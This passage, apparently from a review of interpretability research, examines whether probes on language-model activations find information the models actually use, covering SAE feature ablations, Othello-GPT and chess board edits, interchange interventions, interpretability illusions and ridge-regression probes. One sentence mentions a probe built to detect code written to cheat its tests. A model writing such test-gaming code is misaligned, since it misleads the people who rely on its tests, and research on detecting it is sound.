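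They ranked the 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only on similarity to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random sets flipped 1%.

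The gap was smaller in the robustness checks. Over five resamplings of the data, the shared features flipped 10.5% of answers and the probe-only features 5.9%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The comparison is also biased towards the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their estimated effect on the output.

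Another of their comparisons avoids this problem. They selected 16 features only by how well the features reproduced the probe's score, taking into account how active each feature was as well as its direction. Removing these features flipped 17.6% of answers, while removing the 16 that best matched the probe's direction flipped 6.1%. A feature's match with the probe's direction is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the model, at least in the one model, layer and task the study examined in depth.

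Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, and Tiwari and colleagues take that direction to be causal. So despite the paper's title, this is not a case of a probe reading something the model doesn't use. Their method depends on the SAE capturing what the probe reads. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat its tests, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal, so they did not draw causal conclusions from the features in that case.

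## Changing the information and predicting the new output

Editing a representation is a more specific test than removing it, because the experimenter must predict the new output. This prediction is easiest in a board game, where the rules determine the right answer for any position.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour many times.

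Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, with no board or rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising whole games can't explain this, because a new model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

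Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, but a probe with a hidden layer got as low as 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error of about 26% on an untrained network, so it was not working out the board by itself. They concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy depended on the labels. They relabelled each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it was. With these labels, a linear probe on the same model reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, while a linear probe for black, white and empty reached 75.0%.

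Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1. No weighted sum of m and t gives their product, so a linear probe can fail to read the colour even when linear probes can read both m and t. A hidden layer can compute the product. A linear probe's failure may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong labels.

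There is no evidence that the linear black/white/empty probe, despite its 75% accuracy, reads the effect of flips from the model. In October 2026, Garg trained classifiers on which player had placed each disc, without working out any of the flips. They reached 80% accuracy on the same labels, above the 74% that Garg reports for the linear probe. When the labels were mine, yours and empty, classifiers given the same information reached 81% and the linear probe reached 99%, so that probe does read the effect of flips from the model.

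### Editing the board

To test whether Othello-GPT uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues edited the board one square at a time. At each layer they replaced the activation h with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the probe's direction for the new state of the square and α sets the size of the push. They took the model's N most likely moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the edited board. They then counted the illegal moves on that list and the legal moves missing from it. These are the average numbers of errors over 1,000 positions:

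| Change to the square | No edit | Edit with the nonlinear probe | Edit with the linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The list has exactly as many moves as there are legal ones, so every illegal move on it means a legal one is missing. Errors therefore come in pairs, and an average of 0.10 means that at most one position in twenty had any. The table doesn't include a random push of the same size for comparison, but a random push would be very unlikely to produce the legal moves of a specific different board.

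The nonlinear edits follow the method of Li and colleagues, who adjusted the activation by gradient descent until their probe's output matched the new board. They also tested boards that no legal game can reach. The average error on those boards was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit, so the edits did not work merely by switching the model to another game it had seen in training.

Editing a single layer is usually not enough to make a change last. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the next layer restored the disc's original colour, and the change persisted only after they edited later layers too. Elazar and colleagues saw a similar recovery after removing part-of-speech information from BERT's early layers. The successful edits therefore show that Othello-GPT uses the board directions, but not at which layer.

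The edits also don't show that the model finds legal moves only by using its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right with the first layer at which the model's output layer, applied early, gave all the legal moves. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves by then, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet edits to positions after move 30 still worked, with an average error of 0.112 compared with 1.988 without them. One explanation is that early layers make a rough prediction, which later layers refine using the board.

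Later work traced part of how the model uses board information to predict moves. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short rules about the board could predict the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. Some of these neurons respond when a particular line of discs makes a square legal. The researchers switched off the neurons for one such line and measured how the probability of the move changed. For squares not near the centre, it fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that line made the move legal, compared with 0.76% where a different line did. The effect is specific to the line those neurons respond to, but it is far from complete, so other parts of the model must contribute.

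### A sceptical result from chess

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) studied 24 transformers trained on lists of chess moves, one for each combination of six collections of games and four training objectives. They used linear probes to read the board from each model's last layer. They trained half of the models together with their probes, which barely reduced the number of illegal moves.

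In the main test, a program played White against each model, making only legal moves and trying to force the model into an illegal one. One version chose moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible, which should have worked well if the models relied on that board. But it did worse than random legal moves against all twelve models trained on random games. Against the model trained to predict the next move in ten million random games, it succeeded 54.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for random moves and 97.2% for a version that looked directly for positions where the model favoured an illegal move.

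When the attack on the board did succeed, the model's illegal move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. For models trained on the three largest collections, only 2% to 19% of these moves were legal on the probe's board, so a mistaken board, at least as the probe read it, could not explain most of the errors. For the two smallest collections, 26% to 58% were legal.

Balogh and Jelasity also measured the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activation would most affect the probe's loss, and the direction in which it would most affect the model's own loss. The two directions were nearly at right angles in every model. They conclude that the board states their probes decode have no causal role in most of the models' predictions.

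This conclusion is reasonable for the last layer, but the board information there could be left over from earlier layers that used it, as may be true of phrase boundaries in BERT. The Othello experiment edited activations throughout the model while keeping the moves fixed, whereas the chess attack only changed the moves. Editing the board information in the middle layers of the chess models would be a fairer comparison.

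### Interchange interventions

In the Othello edit, the experimenter chooses the size of the push. An interchange intervention takes the value from another input instead. The model processes a base input and a source input, and the experimenter replaces the base activation's component along v with the source's:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v.

For example, if v carries grammatical number, doing this with a singular base and a plural source should make the model switch from "is" to "are".

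Any direction can go into this formula, including a probe's. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), instead uses gradient descent to adjust v until the output after the interchange is as close as possible to the predicted one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the general form of DAS, which learns a transformation that splits the activation into separate subspaces, one for each variable and one for everything irrelevant to the task.

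A direction that passes this test may still not represent exactly what the experimenter intended. In one of the original experiments, DAS found a representation that seemed to capture perfectly whether one word's meaning entails another's, but closer analysis showed that it could be decomposed into representations of the words' identities.

DAS can also produce effects that depend little on what the model has learned. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared several ways of finding a direction on 29 linguistic tasks, measuring how far an interchange shifted the log-odds towards the source's answer. In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the average shift was 9.95 for DAS, 3.42 for linear probes and 0.01 for random directions. The paper then adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks by replacing the two correct answers with the unrelated words "dog" and "give".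 After subtracting the effect on these arbitrary answers, DAS scored 2.48 and the probes 3.79. Much of DAS's lead therefore came from being able to push the model towards any chosen output.

### Edits that work through an inactive pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how an interchange can succeed along a direction that the unedited model doesn't use. In their smallest example, the model turns a number x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always x, and the signal appears to pass only through the third coordinate. The first coordinate varies with x but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

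With a base of 1 and a source of 5, interchanges along different directions give these results:

| Direction | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First coordinate | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second coordinate | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third coordinate | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Editing along the diagonal works as well as editing the third coordinate. The two inputs have different components along the diagonal because their first coordinates differ, and adding that difference along the diagonal makes the second coordinate nonzero. The edit therefore activates a pathway that is inactive on every normal input.

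Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, which can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had shown that the model passes along a signal for which of the two names came first. The researchers used DAS to look for this signal in the residual stream and inside a nearby MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes little to the task. The layer has 3,072 internal activations but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions can't affect the output.

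The table shows how much each interchange reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A 100% reduction eliminates the preference, and a larger reduction means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| Location | DAS direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

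In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on dimensions that can't influence the output in the unedited model. Replacing the layer's whole activation doesn't help, which is hard to explain if the layer carries the signal. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is generally less prone to the problem, which is some reassurance about the Othello edits.

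Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. In their view, activations naturally vary along directions that don't affect the next layer, and finding such a direction is a discovery about the model's geometry. They also argue that a correct direction can fail the check. When they remove the disconnected part of the third coordinate's direction in the three-coordinate network, an interchange along the rest gives 1.8 instead of 5.

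This last argument fails. The interchange formula requires a unit vector, but the remaining vector is shorter than that and the reply uses it without rescaling. Rescaled to unit length, it gives exactly 5. What remains of the diagonal also gives exactly 5 when rescaled, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the coordinates swaps the two directions.

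Wu and colleagues have a better argument about GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so one that accounts for nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got similar results, flipping about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. The two groups therefore mostly agree on where the signal is, but disagree about whether a partial effect in the MLP layer needs explaining.

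### How the fitting method changes the direction

A probe can also fail an edit because of how researchers fitted it, even when the model has a usable direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. Ordinary least squares chooses the weights with the smallest squared error on the training data. Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. If we describe the activations by their principal components, which are uncorrelated with one another, each component's weight is

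weight = covariance / (variance + λ/n).

Here, the covariance is between the component and the target, the variance is that of the component, and n is the number of examples. Setting λ = 0 gives least squares.

Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the target has a variance of 1. The model uses one direction and ignores another, which barely varies. By chance alone, the unused direction will typically have a covariance with the target of about 0.0001. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights are:

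| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Unused | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.001 |

The least-squares probe points mostly along the direction the model doesn't use. This hardly affects the probe's predictions, because the unused direction varies so little that even a weight of 1 changes them by only about 0.01. But it makes the edit much less effective. An interchange along the least-squares direction moves the used component only about 6% of the way from the base to the source, while one along the ridge direction moves it almost all the way.

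Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B, using the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century. They swapped one component between two people's activations and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to that of the person the component came from. The intervention loss is the mean squared error in decades.

| Method | Probe loss on its training data | Intervention loss | Angle to the DAS direction |
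|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe fitted the birth years best, but editing along its direction was no better than making no edit. Editing along the ridge probe's direction roughly halved the loss to 7.1, which is still a typical miss of about 2.7 decades.

This is a workshop paper, and its main experiments have no train/test split. The researchers also chose the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, which favours ridge in the comparison because least squares has no setting to tune. In a separate check that held out 20% of the data, the least-squares probe's loss rose from 0.05 in training to 0.38 on new names, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. For Llama, testing accuracy on new data would therefore have revealed the problem without any intervention.

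That was not true of a second, much smaller transformer, trained on sequences from a simple random process with three hidden states. The probes were trained to predict the probability of each state. On held-out sequences, the least-squares probe's error was about a tenth of the ridge probe's, yet edits along its directions had almost no effect on the output. The theory covers only probes that predict continuous quantities, so it doesn't directly apply to the classifiers that most probing studies use.
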